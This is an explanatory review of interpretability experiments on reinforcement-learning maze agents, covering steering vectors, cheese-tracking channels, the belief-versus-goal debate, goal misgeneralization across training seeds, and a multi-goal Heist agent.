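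A commenter under Turner's post turned the claim into an equation. Let f be the function that the remaining layers compute, s the coefficient of the cheese vector, C, and t the coefficient of the top-right vector, T. The change that the two edits make together is:

diff(s, t) = f(A + sC + tT) − f(A)

The effects are additive if:

diff(s, t) = diff(s, 0) + diff(0, t)

Suppose that at a decision square the agent has a 0.20 probability of moving towards the corner, and that subtracting the cheese vector raises this to 0.90 while adding the top-right vector raises it to 0.60. Adding both increases, 0.70 and 0.40, to the original 0.20 would give an impossible probability of 1.30, so the effects on action probabilities can't always be additive. They might be additive in the numbers the network converts into probabilities, but a picture of a vector field isn't enough to establish that.

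The lack of interference is less surprising given where the vectors act. The cheese vector changes activations near the cheese, and the top-right vector changes those near the added corridor. If the two places are far enough apart, the vectors change different activations at the edited layer. They are more likely to interfere when the cheese is close to the corridor.

This combination is also a fairly easy test because both edits encourage the agent to leave the cheese and go to the corner. A harder test would add the top-right vector while setting an activation in channel 55 to attract the agent somewhere else. The team could then compare the agent's behavior with the compromise the equation predicts.

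### Why each vector works in only one direction

Subtracting the top-right vector has almost no effect in seeds 0 and 2, which matches the results from the 100 mazes. The cheese vector has the opposite limitation, since subtracting it changes the agent's behaviour but adding it does very little. If either vector simply turned a motivation up or down, adding and subtracting it should both have an effect.

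One commenter proposed that the vectors affect what the network detects. On this account, adding the top-right vector makes the network detect a path that doesn't exist, while subtracting it makes no difference because there is no path to remove. This extends Grietzer's account of why adding the cheese vector has so little effect.

Another reader gave an example of how an illusory path could change the agent's choice. Suppose the agent values a square according to its horizontal position, x, plus its vertical position, y, with a bonus of 10 for finding the cheese:

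value = x + y + 10 × [found cheese]

A 13×13 maze in the middle of the grid has its top-right square at (19, 19), which is worth 38. Cheese at (15, 15) is worth 40, so the agent goes there. But if the agent detects a path to the extreme corner at (25, 25), which is worth 50, it heads there instead, even though its values haven't changed. The reader acknowledged that this formula was probably far too simple, but it shows why we can't tell from behaviour alone that the vector has strengthened a desire for the corner.

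A third commenter objected that the network probably uses any representation of a path to compute an "affinity" for the top right. Subtracting from that affinity should weaken the agent's attraction to the corner, whether or not a path exists. The question is therefore whether the edited layer contains something closer to a path or to an affinity. If it contains a path, editing an affinity at a later layer might either strengthen or weaken the attraction, depending on the direction of the edit.

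The way the team computed the top-right vector favours the path explanation. Adding a corridor presumably raises some activations that respond to open squares and lowers some that respond to walls. Subtracting the vector does the reverse, but the original maze already has solid wall where the corridor would go. As with the cheese vector, pushing activations further below zero doesn't affect the next block's convolutions. Other activations may rise, which would strengthen the signs of a wall that the network has already detected.

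On this account, the limitation depends on which maze the team edits. Subtracting the vector in a maze that already has the corridor should make the mouse less attracted to the extreme corner. On the starting square, the subtraction exactly restores the activations for the original maze without the corridor, so it must reduce the attraction whenever adding the corridor increased it. Testing whether the subtraction still works as the mouse moves would be more informative.

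But the rule doesn't always hold, because adding the cheese vector worked in seed 0 for the 6×6 network, which could presumably already detect the cheese there.

### Why such large edits don't wreck the computation

Turner was puzzled that these edits worked at all. Training never exposed the network to activations with a vector added, and its later layers are highly nonlinear, so doubling an input needn't double the output. He asked why the edits didn't break the network's internal computations, why adding ten times the top-right vector still gave roughly reasonable behaviour, and why a vector computed in one maze worked in others.

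One commenter suggested that small to medium-sized networks may represent many things approximately linearly, as directions in activation space, citing Neel Nanda's work on a network that plays Othello and earlier work by Chris Olah on convolutional networks. Adding a direction would then add the thing it represents and leave most other information intact. This could explain why the difference between two forward passes is meaningful. It can't be the full explanation, because if the remaining layers were also linear, subtracting the vector would have an equal and opposite effect to adding it, which it doesn't.

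A second commenter suggested that the network is approximately linear over limited ranges and switches between them. For example, when negative values are set to zero, subtracting up to 3 from an activation of 3 lowers it steadily, but subtracting more has no further effect. A very large addition might push the network into a range where it has no useful representation, and its behaviour would break down, as it does in seed 0 at a coefficient of 20.

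A third suggested explanation for transfer was that the vector might influence how the network weighs different computations, without carrying out any of them itself. The network would still use the actual maze to find a route, which would explain why the agent navigates competently with a vector from a different maze. This explanation fits seed 2 better than seed 60, where the agent navigates well but goes to the wrong place.

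The same commenter proposed measuring how the outputs of the next few layers change as α moves gradually through zero. If the response bends sharply near zero, those layers could explain why adding the vector works but subtracting it doesn't. If the response is almost linear there, the cause must lie deeper in the network.

Part of Turner's puzzle has a simpler answer. When the agent is on the starting square and α = 1, the edited activations are the same ones the network computes for a maze with the corridor, so there is no reason to expect them to break anything. Even with α = 10, the vector doesn't change activations far from the corridor, so the network keeps its information about the walls there. But a strong enough disturbance in one corner can still affect the agent's moves throughout the maze, because of the fully connected layer.

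## Did the edits change the agent's goal or only where it took the cheese to be?

The channel edits and the cheese vector probably changed where the network located the cheese without changing its tendency to pursue cheese. The top-right vector isn't about cheese, but it may have changed where the network detected an open path. Beliefs and goals are hard to separate in this agent because the agent uses the cheese's location almost only to decide where to go.

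### Belief or motivation?

In a comment on the March post by Mini and colleagues, a reader asked why the team described channel 55 as part of the agent's "cheese-seeking motivation". The reader thought the channel was at least as likely to encode the agent's belief about where the cheese is, since that belief is what you'd expect to change when someone moves the cheese. On this view, editing channel 55 changed where the agent took the cheese to be but left its goal alone, much as moving a restaurant's sign can send a hungry visitor to the wrong door without changing what the visitor wants.

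Turner replied that he would count changing where the agent thinks the cheese is as part of changing its motivation. By "cheese-seeking motivation" he meant the part of a forward pass that draws the agent to a target area, whose location depends on where the cheese is, if there is any. Channel 55 belongs to that part. He added that any motivation must eventually break down into simple operations that aren't motivational themselves, and that people looking at one of them will at first wonder where the motivation is.

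Turner is right that we shouldn't expect to find a single component that "wants" cheese. But his definition covers both a computation and the values that pass through it, and the edits change only the values. The weights stay the same, so the later layers still steer the agent towards the location the channels indicate. If we call this a new motivation, we can no longer use the word to distinguish an agent with a new goal from one with false information.

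The team's name for its finding, a "motivational API", fits the reader's objection quite well, because an API is a set of inputs through which one program controls another without altering it.

Grietzer spoke of motivation because, he suggested, the channels encourage cheese-seeking under slightly different conditions. He described each one as a "perceptual gate" to its own cheese-pursuing computation. If the channels only encoded the cheese's location, we might expect the later layers to use them interchangeably, and they don't seem to. But a gate that opens when the network detects cheese is still perceptual, and the different conditions could come entirely from the later layers, which the team hadn't traced.

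### What retargetability means

Retargetability is a behavioural measure of how well someone can send the agent to a chosen place by editing its activations. The path-probability scores measure this, and they would be the same whether an edit changed where the agent took the cheese to be or gave it a new goal. In *Paper*, the post that announced the October results, Turner, Mini and colleagues (2023) say the scores show how well they can control the agent through "internal goal representations". The scores do show control, but calling the channels goal representations takes a side on whether the edits changed the agent's goal.

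The edits could have worked in three ways:

- **Edited perception:** the activations are evidence about what is in the maze, and the edit gives the later layers false evidence.
- **Edited target:** the activations mark a place to go. Cheese normally sets the mark, but the edit can move it without making the network detect cheese there.
- **Edited motivation:** the activations determine how strongly something attracts the agent, wherever that thing is.

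These make different predictions:

| Edit | If it changes perception | If it changes a target | If it changes motivation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting an activation in channel 55 | The agent treats the place as it would treat real cheese there, and often ignores it far from the corner | The agent goes to the place, wherever it is | The agent pursues the real cheese more or less strongly |
| Subtracting the cheese vector | The agent ignores cheese at one place | The agent ignores cheese at one place | The agent ignores cheese everywhere |
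| Adding the cheese vector | Little changes if the network already detects the cheese | The pull towards that place may grow | The agent pursues cheese more strongly everywhere |
| Adding the top-right vector | The agent acts as if the corridor were open | The agent goes to a fixed place in the image | The agent goes to the top-right corner of any maze |

The cheese vector doesn't work in mazes where the cheese is somewhere else, which is the clearest evidence that the edits didn't change the mouse's motivation. The channel edits are also hard to explain as a change in motivation, because wanting cheese more or less wouldn't send the mouse to an empty square.

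It is harder to tell whether the edits changed where the agent perceived the cheese to be or the target it moved toward. The channel edits tend to fail in places where the agent also ignores real cheese, which a change in perception would directly explain. A change in target could also explain this if the later layers give less weight to marks in some parts of the maze, but those layers would then be treating a mark just as they treat cheese.

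The two explanations make different predictions for an agent that uses the cheese's location for more than one purpose. A false belief about the location should affect all of those purposes, while a new target should affect only where the agent goes. The maze network also uses the location to estimate future reward, through a critic that shares the actor's convolutional layers. If setting channel 55 makes the network detect cheese, the critic's estimate should rise when the false cheese is close to the mouse. If the edit only moves the actor's target, the estimate should stay about the same.

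This test would be informative but not conclusive, because the critic might also use the target to predict whether the mouse will soon be rewarded. Mini and colleagues mention unpublished work on how often the actor and the critic agree, but that doesn't answer this question, because the two could agree about a false piece of cheese as well as a real one.

### Does the top-right vector escape the objection?

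The team made the top-right vector from two mazes, one with an added corridor, and kept the cheese in the same place in both. So the vector can't simply be a belief about where the cheese is. The edited agent also passes the cheese to reach the corner, which shows that it is attracted to something other than cheese.

But the network also detects corridors. One commenter proposed that the vector works by making the network detect a path that isn't there. If so, the original objection applies to walls instead of cheese, since the vector may have changed only where the agent took the walls to be and not its goal.

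The layer could also mix perception and motivation. Its activations near the corridor might encode both that a path is open and that this part of the image is worth visiting. Subtracting the activations for the original maze would keep both kinds of information, so we can't tell from how the vector was computed which one moves the agent.

One test would be to place the mouse on the maze's top-right square, add the vector, and see whether the mouse tries to walk through the wall. Suppose the corridor used to compute the vector led right from that square. If the vector makes the network detect an open path, the probability of moving right should increase despite the wall. If it only makes the corner more attractive, there is no reason for that move to become more likely when the mouse is already there.

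The unedited agent might already push against walls in the corner, so the test would need to compare corridors that leave the square in different directions. The result would also be somewhat ambiguous, because the vector least resembles a real corridor when the mouse is near the corner.

### Testing one layer at a time

The reader who asked about subtracting the cheese vector at other layers expected the subtraction to stop working where the network had begun to plan. To test this properly, the team would compute a separate cheese vector for each layer, subtract it in the same 100 mazes, and compare the action probabilities with those for mazes without cheese. If subtraction had the same effect as removing the cheese through most of the network, the network would be keeping information about the cheese fairly separate until late in the forward pass. If the effects differed from an early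 layer onward, it would be combining that information with other information sooner.

Any dependence on the mouse's position breaks the match, though. The vector is computed with the mouse at its starting square, and the effects of the mouse and the cheese increasingly overlap as information spreads through the convolutions. The subtraction could therefore become less accurate even if the agent does no planning.

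Recomputing the vector after every move wouldn't help, because the subtraction would then give exactly the activations for a maze without cheese, at every layer, whatever the network was doing. The test can only find where the cheese's effect starts to depend on where the mouse is. This is still worth knowing, since the network must combine information about the cheese and the mouse's position to choose a direction, but it could do so without planning a route.

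The test also would not distinguish a belief ("there is cheese at this place") from a target ("go to this place"), because both can stay the same while the mouse moves. If subtraction worked up to the last convolutional layer, the earlier activations could represent either one.

### What the forecasters expected

Some readers anticipated this dispute before the team published any results. Turner had asked them to forecast whether one could edit what the agent was trying to do, such as going to location A, without damaging its general ability to solve mazes. One respondent put the probability at about 12%, provided the edit was "more nontrivial than editing where it perceives the cheese". Another put it at 30%.

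The respondent who said 12% had excluded edits to what the agent perceives, which is the kind of edit the team made if the objection is right. The retargeting results count against the forecast if channel 55 represents a goal, but not if it represents where the agent perceives the cheese to be. The forecast can't be scored until someone settles which of these the channel represents.

Turner had also asked whether something that influenced the network's decisions would be stored in an obviously readable form, such as a positive activation where the agent was "trying" to go. The same respondent put the probability at 99% if detecting the cheese in the early layers counted, but at only 15% for the inputs to the fully connected layer. The other respondent put it at 50% without making this distinction.

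Channel 55 is between those two points. The direction channels in the last convolutional layer are closer to what the respondent thought unlikely, although they don't indicate a destination.

Other questions are easier to score:

| Question | First respondent | Second respondent | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the team easily send the agent to a range of places by editing at most 0.01% of activations? | 35% | 10% | Partly. One activation is about 0.003% of the layer, but many distant targets fail |
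| Can an edit reduce how often the agent gets the cheese by 90%, without greatly reducing how often it reaches the corner? | 70% | No answer | Probably. The median probability of moving towards the cheese fell by about 96% |
| Does the agent plan with a single internal objective? | 0.5% | 10% | The team found no sign of one |
| Does it have several goals that depend on context? | "Depends on your definition" | 60% | Still disputed |

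The published result only roughly matches the second question, because the team measured the agent's first move from the decision square and the question asked about reaching the cheese. The respondent gave a 99% reduction a 55% chance, but we can't tell from the published figure whether the reduction was that large.

Respondents who commented on the cheese's location mostly expected the network to represent it. Two gave a 60% chance, and one a 70% chance, that simple linear models could recover its coordinates with over 70% accuracy from about halfway through the network. Another was 80% confident that its exact location could be read from somewhere in the network. So finding channels that track the cheese was not very surprising, though it was more surprising that changing one number in them could redirect the mouse.

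### Retargeting a search process

The distinction between beliefs and goals matters for a proposal called "retargeting the search". *Searching for Goals*, a later study of a game-playing agent, credits the idea to a 2022 post by Wentworth. The proposal assumes that a capable AI system may contain a general search process, which considers possible plans and selects the one that best meets some criterion. If researchers could find this process and where the system stores its criterion, they could replace the criterion with their own.

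A chess program shows how this would work. It considers sequences of moves, scores the positions they lead to, and chooses the move with the best prospects. If a programmer reversed the scores, the same search would find ways to lose as skilfully as it had found ways to win, without any new tactics.

Redirecting a trained network's search to a new target would require the search to be separate enough from its target that researchers could change the target without damaging the search. They would also have to express the new target in terms the network already uses. If both were possible, they could align a system without first finding a training reward that reliably produced the goal they wanted.

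On his website, Turner captions the maze animation "locally retargeting the search". The description is understandable, because the maze results show that changing one activation can change an agent's destination without ruining its navigation. One reader of his post on the top-right vector had given up on retargeting because edits tended to break a model's internal computations, but was now thinking of returning to it.

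They are weak evidence for the full proposal, because the team found no search process. A team member was asked whether a larger network or more training might produce an explicit path-finding algorithm such as A*, which explores possible routes and keeps track of the most promising ones. The team member considered this basically ruled out without substantial changes to the architecture, and thought search was very awkward to represent in a deep convolutional network.

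The maze network's depth gives some support to this. A simple way to find a route is to mark every open square next to the cheese, then every open square next to those, and so on until the marks reach the mouse. Each round advances one square, so cheese forty steps away takes forty rounds. The network has only fifteen convolutions and no memory that would let it continue the search on the next move.

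The network could still do a limited kind of route-finding. The respondent who gave the 12% forecast expected information to spread from both the cheese and the mouse, with the coarser channels storing which nearby places were connected. This method could cover several squares per layer and would work best over short distances. The team's experiments neither confirm it nor rule it out.

Some agents that play the box-pushing game Sokoban do plan internally. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues present one in *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans* as an example of a "mesa-optimizer", a trained network that itself performs optimization. Its convolutional layers have memory, so it can keep developing a plan over several steps. But according to *Searching for Goals*, the game itself makes retargeting this agent infeasible.

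### Would belief edits work on a more capable agent?

The reader who raised the original objection accepted that changing the agent's belief about the cheese could redirect it, but didn't expect this to give reliable control over a more capable agent. If an agent's plans are complicated enough, we can't easily predict which false belief will produce the behaviour we want. The reader's examples were putting the red balls in the blue basket and petting all the cats in the environment.

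Suppose an agent wants to keep a room tidy, and we want it to put the red balls in the blue basket. If we made it believe that the balls belong there, it might still tidy something else first, move the basket, or ask someone else to do the job. What it does depends on its other beliefs and on how it plans, so we would have to anticipate both to choose a false belief that produces the result we want. Changing what it values could be more dependable, because it would then plan towards that result.

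Making the agent detect cheese in the bottom right when none is there often sends it to the top right instead, because detecting cheese in the bottom right doesn't reliably make the agent pursue it. To get the agent to the bottom right, the team would need to give it a different false belief or change how its later layers respond to the cheese's location.

The reader thought an agent might have other parts that do allow reliable control, and would call those its values. A utility function is the classic example, although the reader acknowledged that reinforcement learning agents might not have one. Turner agreed that editing beliefs wouldn't scale in this way. He also didn't think retargeting the search in an artificial general intelligence would be very practical, and said this wasn't his main reason for studying the maze agent. He was more interested in how training produces motivations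 and what that could teach researchers about designing better training.

*Searching for Goals* reports a direct search for something like values in a more complicated agent. The agent is a transformer with about five million weights, trained for a billion steps on Craftax, a two-dimensional survival game inspired by Minecraft. It earns rewards for a series of achievements that require gathering resources, making tools and fighting monsters.

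The study first trained linear probes, simple models that predict a quantity from a network's activations, to identify which of several subgoals the agent was pursuing. The probes were accurate, but so were probes that received only the raw observation. Using the probes' directions as steering vectors didn't make the agent pursue other goals. The study concludes that the agent doesn't seem to represent these goals explicitly. The failed steering is better evidence for this than the probe results are, because a network might represent a goal internally even when the goal can also be predicted from the observation.

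Editing weights worked better. The study trained copies of the agent on new rewards, such as one for killing cows, and transferred the weights that had changed most into the original agent. Transferring 500 to 50,000 of the five million weights was enough for the original to do as well on the new task as the retrained copy. This comes closer to changing a motivation than the maze edits do, because it changes how the agent responds to its observations without changing the observations themselves.

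But these changes still don't retarget a search. The study found no common set of weights that could be pointed at any goal, and each new goal needed its own round of training. It interprets the changes as strengthening learned reflexes, such as attacking a nearby cow, and found no long-range planning to redirect.

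## Do other networks trained on the same maze task behave alike?

Most of the maze networks that Langosco and colleagues trained respond to the cheese vector much as the main one does, and similar distances predict whether they reach the cheese. But these networks all came from the same training code, and two later studies examined an existing network. Other researchers have trained well over a thousand new maze agents for different experiments and found that agents trained in exactly the same way can prefer different objects. Nobody appears to have repeated the 2023 steering experiments on newly trained copies of the agent.

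### The fourteen siblings

Langosco and colleagues trained one network for each size of cheese region, so there are fourteen other networks besides the main n = 5 network. Turner had avoided looking at their results so that he could test his predictions. Before trying the cheese vector on them, he recorded an 80% chance that it would visibly work in at least seven. He would count it as working if, in a maze where the agent goes to the cheese, subtracting the vector left far fewer arrows pointing to the cheese.

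Turner found that he could load almost any of the other networks into the team's notebook, rerun it, and see the same effect. The n = 1 network passes only trivially. Its cheese was always on the top-right square during training, so it learned to go there and never detours for cheese elsewhere. The n = 2 network is ambiguous because it rarely moves towards cheese. The other twelve count as successes, although the n = 14 agent weakly avoids the cheese after the subtraction. Turner thought a smaller coefficient might work better for it.

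Turner judged these results by eye from vector fields and gives no success rates. Part of the outcome was guaranteed, because subtracting the vector is identical to deleting the cheese on the starting square and on many other squares in large mazes, whatever the network's weights. The other networks are useful mainly as evidence that the subtraction still works closer to the cheese, where the two edits differ.

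Turner doesn't report trying the channel edits or the top-right vector on the other networks. Anyone who did would have to find the cheese-tracking channels again in each one, since there is no reason to expect channel 55 to do the same thing in separately trained networks.

Mini and colleagues fitted the main network's three-feature regression to every network from n = 3 to n = 15, using about 550 mazes for each. They left out n = 1 and n = 2 because those agents didn't pursue cheese outside the 5×5 region.

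| Feature | Range of coefficients | Sign in the 13 networks |
|---|---|---|
| Straight-line distance, cheese to top-right square | −2.286 to −1.212 | Negative in all |
| Steps, decision square to cheese | −1.606 to −0.276 | Negative in all |
| Straight-line distance, decision square to cheese | −0.745 to +0.150 | Negative in nine, zero at n = 3, 11 and 12, positive at n = 14 |

The feature whose coefficient changes sign across networks is the one the team already doubted in the main network. Its coefficient is negative in nine networks, and in two of those it is within 0.05 of zero.

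Single coefficients are unreliable in samples this small. For the n = 5 network, the coefficient for the number of steps was slightly larger in magnitude than the one for straight-line distance to the cheese in the main regression (−0.577 against −0.516), but less than half as large in the smaller sample (−0.348 against −0.745). The positive value at n = 14 could therefore easily be noise.

The coefficient for the cheese's distance to the corner shows no trend toward zero as the area where agents found cheese during training widens. It is −1.278 at n = 5 and −1.726 at n = 15. However, the coefficient measures how sharply the outcome depends on distance, so an agent trained with a wider area could have a similar coefficient and still reach the cheese far more often. Mini and colleagues don't give each agent's success rate, but a member of the team mentioned that even the n = 15 agent sometimes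 goes to the corner.

Each n has only one network, so we can't tell whether an odd result, such as the one for n = 14, comes from the size of the cheese region or from chance in that training run.

### Channels that give directions

In *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze-solving policy network*, a 2023 post, Betley investigates why the main network takes the mouse to the cheese in some mazes and to the corner in others. Betley used the maze team's software and wrote the post as a final project for ARENA, an AI safety training programme.

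The method starts from two mazes that differ by a single wall. In one, the mouse must go up to reach the cheese, and in the other it must go right. A part of the network with the same activations in both mazes can't be what distinguishes the two moves, so the parts to examine are those whose activations differ a lot.

Channel 121 in the last convolutional layer differed strongly between the two mazes. Betley added up all its activations, which are never negative at that point, for both mazes and for rotated versions of them. The sums were 36.7 and 35.3 in the two cases where the path to the cheese led up, and at most 10.4 in the other six. The high values appear only around the mouse. Channel 73 behaves the same way for moves to the right.

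Betley then collected 25×25 mazes in which the mouse stood on the decision square and the channel's sum was above 30, a strong signal to go up or right. The table combines the results for the two channels.

| Channel and cheese position | Signal leads to the cheese | Signal leads to the corner | Mouse's likeliest move follows the signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 121 (up), cheese in the top-right region | 99.5% | 0.5% | 99.7% |
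| 121 (up), cheese elsewhere | 39.1% | 60.9% | 95.1% |
| 73 (right), cheese in the top-right region | 98% | 2% | 98% |
| 73 (right), cheese elsewhere | 33% | 67% | 98% |

The mouse nearly always follows the signal, but the signal no longer reliably points to the cheese. Betley notes that the contrast is probably somewhat exaggerated, because decision squares tend to be nearer to both the cheese and the corner when the cheese is in the familiar region. Betley also found that channel 121 is less likely to indicate the direction of the cheese when the cheese is farther from the corner, which is consistent with the behavioural statistics.

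The figures for channel 121 show another small asymmetry. When the cheese is outside the region, the mouse ignores a signal that leads to the cheese about 11% of the time, but ignores one that leads to the corner less than 1% of the time. Other channels must also influence the move, and on balance they seem to push the mouse towards the corner.

To test whether channel 121 affects behaviour, Betley set it to zero throughout 1,000 runs in 15×15 mazes with the cheese in the bottom-right corner, where a tendency to go up should usually be harmful. The agent found the cheese in 52% of the mazes, compared with 40% without the edit. It succeeded in 157 mazes where the original agent had failed, and the reverse happened in 35. Random variation in the agent's moves alone would produce roughly equal numbers of gains and losses.

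This is good evidence that the channel matters, but it doesn't show that the edit repairs the agent's goal. An agent that is less inclined to go up will do better whenever the cheese is at the bottom. In 42% of the mazes, the agent missed the cheese both with and without the edit. A single channel doesn't control the decision either. When Betley zeroed sixteen direction-related channels in one of the original mazes, the vector field changed a lot, but the mouse would still have gone to the cheese.

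The cheese-tracking channels mark the cheese's position even when it is far from the corner, but seven convolutions later, channels 121 and 73 often indicate the way to the corner instead. So at least part of the failure arises between these layers, before the fully connected layer. Convolutions can produce this failure even though they use the same filters everywhere, because by the last one each position's output can depend on the whole image, including its edges.

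Betley suggests that many such components each push towards a move, and that the final layers add up the pushes and output the move with the most support. It is unknown why some components push towards the corner. Betley's "wild guess" is that the agent first learned to go to the corner, then to the cheese, and that training ended before the older tendency disappeared. Examining copies of the network saved at different stages of training would test this.

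### Other tests on a pretrained network

Trim and Grayston also used a pretrained network from Langosco and colleagues, apparently the same n = 5 one. Their behavioural tests agree with the earlier work, but they describe only one maze for each:

- With no cheese in the maze, the agent went up with a probability of over 80%.
- This wasn't just a habit of going up. When a move to the left was the better way to make progress, the agent chose it with a probability of 96%.
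- With the cheese in the bottom left, the agent went right with a probability of 69%.
- With the mouse already in the top-right corner, the agent went down with a probability of about 51% and left, towards the cheese, with a probability of under 10%.

They included the last test because they suspected the agent might use the corner as a stopping point on the way to the cheese. If it did, it should have headed for the cheese after reaching the corner. The result is evidence against this, but one maze can't rule it out.

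They also made saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect an output. With the cheese in the bottom left, the map highlighted the mouse and a broad area in the top right, but the cheese only faintly. In a maze where the mouse was equally far from the cheese and the top right, the map strongly highlighted the cheese, yet the mouse moved away from it. Cheese could affect the output without attracting the mouse.

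Trim and Grayston looked at channels one at a time and found none that responded specifically to the cheese, either in the first layer or at the start of the second IMPALA block. This doesn't conflict with Grietzer and Turner's finding of eleven cheese-tracking channels, which are a few convolutions later. Trim and Grayston's grouping method, which uses all the channels at once, did pick out the cheese in the first layer. The early layers may therefore encode the cheese's location in combinations of channels, which looking at single channels would miss.

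Using PixCol, the tool they built to colour these groups, Trim and Grayston also found a hint of how the network finds routes. In the network's second convolution, the pattern around the mouse seemed to spread along the open paths, with one version for "right" and another for "up". They compare this to a flood fill, which marks squares outward from a starting point, but say the patterns are fuzzy and need more study.

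Neither they nor Betley can show how common any of these features are, because they didn't train another network.

### When only the random seed changes

Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) studied variation between training runs in a much larger experiment, reported in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*. They trained over 1,000 maze agents and tested them in more than 10 million episodes. They started from another result by Langosco and colleagues, who trained agents to reach a yellow line and then had them choose between a yellow gem and a red line. The agents usually chose the gem, so they seemed to have learned the goal's colour rather than its shape.

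In that experiment, the agent often couldn't see one of its options, because shrinking the picture to 64×64 pixels erased the line about half the time and the gem about 20% of the time. Ramanauskas and Şimşek used 5×5 mazes without padding or dead ends, and redrew the objects in pure colours. These changes also cut the training time from about 40 hours to 40 minutes on a graphics processor, which made it practical to train 100 agents at a time. The agents in each group differed only in their training seed, which set the network's initial weights and the mazes it trained on.

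Most agents trained on the yellow line again preferred the yellow gem to a red line. When the line was green, many preferred the line, but others preferred the gem. Nearly all the agents could still navigate well.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek attribute this to how the image is stored. A colour image consists of three grids of numbers, for red, green and blue, and yellow is bright in both the red and the green grid. An agent can therefore find a yellow line using either grid, and nothing in training favours one over the other. An agent that relies on red will find a yellow gem easier to detect than a green line, while one that relies on green can detect both.

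The explanation fits a further test on black backgrounds, in which the agents split roughly evenly between a red line and a green one. But it is incomplete. An agent's choice between those two lines accounted for only 56% of the variation in its choice between the yellow gem and the red line. Another 100 agents were trained on a red line, which is visible in only one grid against black, so they couldn't choose between grids. They still split about evenly between a yellow line and a red gem, and Ramanauskas and Şimşek couldn't explain why.

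They then trained 512 agents to reach a white line and tested each on eleven pairs of objects, with 1,000 mazes per pair. One agent strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while still navigating very well. Another did worse than random movement when both lines were red, green or blue. The search covered so many measurements that it was bound to turn up some flukes. They dismiss a set of apparently circular preferences as almost certainly statistical, but a strong preference over 1,000 mazes is much harder to attribute to chance.

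### What this means for a single network

Suppose one training run in 500 produces a network with some unusual trait. A study of one network has a 0.2% chance of including such a network, and a study of fifteen has about a 3% chance. The maze team is therefore unlikely to have picked such an outlier, but no one could tell whether it had by studying only one network.

The more common kind of variation is a greater concern. Someone who tested only one of the agents trained on black backgrounds could have concluded that maze agents prefer green lines, and would have been wrong about roughly half the others. Ramanauskas and Şimşek warn that an explanation of a model's behaviour may no longer hold once the model is retrained with a different seed.

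The cheese vector is fairly safe from this objection. It worked in thirteen networks, counting the main one, and if only half of all training runs produced a suitable network, the chance of getting thirteen in a row would be 1 in 8,192. A rarer failure could have gone unnoticed, since a method that fails in one run in ten would still work in all thirteen networks about a quarter of the time. Both figures treat the networks as repeated runs of one procedure, although their cheese regions differed. The eleven channels, the retargeting scores, the top-right vector and Betley's direction channels have less support, because the published evidence for each comes from the n = 5 network.

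### Newly trained agents

Mini trained some new networks with the same architecture in 2023, and the team said these networks behaved similarly. This is the closest thing to a direct replication, but all the steering measurements in the October paper come from the original n = 5 network.

Later researchers have rebuilt the task for other purposes. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) includes a maze task called Cheese in the Corner, written from scratch in JAX, a library for fast numerical computing. A setting controls how often the cheese appears at a random position instead of in the top left corner.

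Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 298 new agents to find coloured shapes in 8×8 mazes. Some agents had one goal throughout training, while others learned a first goal and then a second. They tested each agent on 276 pairs of objects, many of which it had never seen, and gave every object a score for each agent. In about 90% of the pairs held back for testing, these scores correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often. The new agents, like the original one, therefore behaved fairly coherently in situations that training hadn't covered.

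However, shape influenced these agents' choices more than colour did, the reverse of what Langosco and colleagues had found. The larger images, with 16 pixels to a maze square instead of two or three, may have made shapes easier to recognize. Image size can't be the whole explanation, because shapes were also visible in Ramanauskas and Şimşek's small mazes, where colour usually mattered more.

Brown and Young also found that a preference from the first stage of training often survived the second, even when the new goal shared no feature with the old one. This makes Betley's guess about a leftover attraction to the corner more plausible, although the main maze agent never had a separate stage in which only the corner earned a reward. Brown and Young used one seed per agent, so they couldn't directly measure how much otherwise identical runs differ by chance. They argue that their many similar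 training sequences partly make up for this.

Their evidence is behavioural and doesn't show whether the cheese vector or the channel edits would work in a new network. No other study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have retrained the cheese-seeking agent and repeated those edits. The closest work is *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target*, which extends the approach to an agent with several objects to collect.

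## What happens when an agent has several objects to pursue?

An agent that collects several objects in a fixed order may use the same channels for all of them, with the level of activation indicating which object comes next. Researchers at the University of Cape Town found this in an agent that plays Heist, another Procgen game. They redirected the agent by adding the same number to every activation in a layer, and by setting the activations for parts of the maze to zero. Researchers studying an agent in the survival game Craftax couldn't redirect it through its activations and had to change its weights instead.

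### The Heist agent

*How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target* summarizes a master's thesis that Jonathan Shock supervised. In Heist, the agent must reach a gem in a maze. Up to three locked doors block the way, and each opens only with the key of its colour. In a level with all three doors, the agent must fetch the blue, green and red keys in that order before it can reach the gem.

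The network has five convolutional layers, compared with fifteen in the maze network. The researchers took this design from Hilton and colleagues' work on CoinRun because they wanted fewer layers to analyse. The smaller network didn't learn a successful policy from the usual fixed set of 200 to 500 levels, so they trained it on an unlimited supply of new ones. After about 800 million steps of PPO training, it had mastered the game, with an average reward of 9.99.

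The researchers had planned to study how the agent chooses among targets, and they found that its choice had little to do with efficiency. When they removed all the barriers so that the agent could walk straight to the gem, it still went for the blue key first about 93% of the time, even though keys are useless in a maze without locks. Like the maze agent's trips to the corner, this is a habit that helped the agent in training and persists when it is no longer useful.

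### One set of channels for every object

To see how the network tells the objects apart, the researchers built a T-shaped maze with the agent at the base and one object at the end of an arm. They let the agent walk to the object once. At every step they made four versions of the picture that differed only in the object shown (blue key, green key, red key or gem), and recorded the network's activations for each. They then averaged each channel's activations over the whole picture.

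The same channels in the later layers were active for all four objects, though at different levels, and none seemed specific to one object. As the agent walked, a channel's average activation rose and fell in nearly the same way whichever object was there. The average correlation between the four objects' activation curves was 0.956 in conv3a and 0.931 in conv4a, the last two convolutional layers.

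Correlation ignores differences in height. The sequences 1, 3, 2 and 6, 8, 7 have a correlation of exactly 1, although the second is always five higher. So the high correlations show only that the curves have the same shape, which we should expect because the maze and the agent's steps were identical in all four versions. Even a channel that responded only to blue keys might show parallel curves if it also responded a little to the agent's movement. The gap between the curves, which appears in many channels and for all four objects, is better evidence for shared channels.

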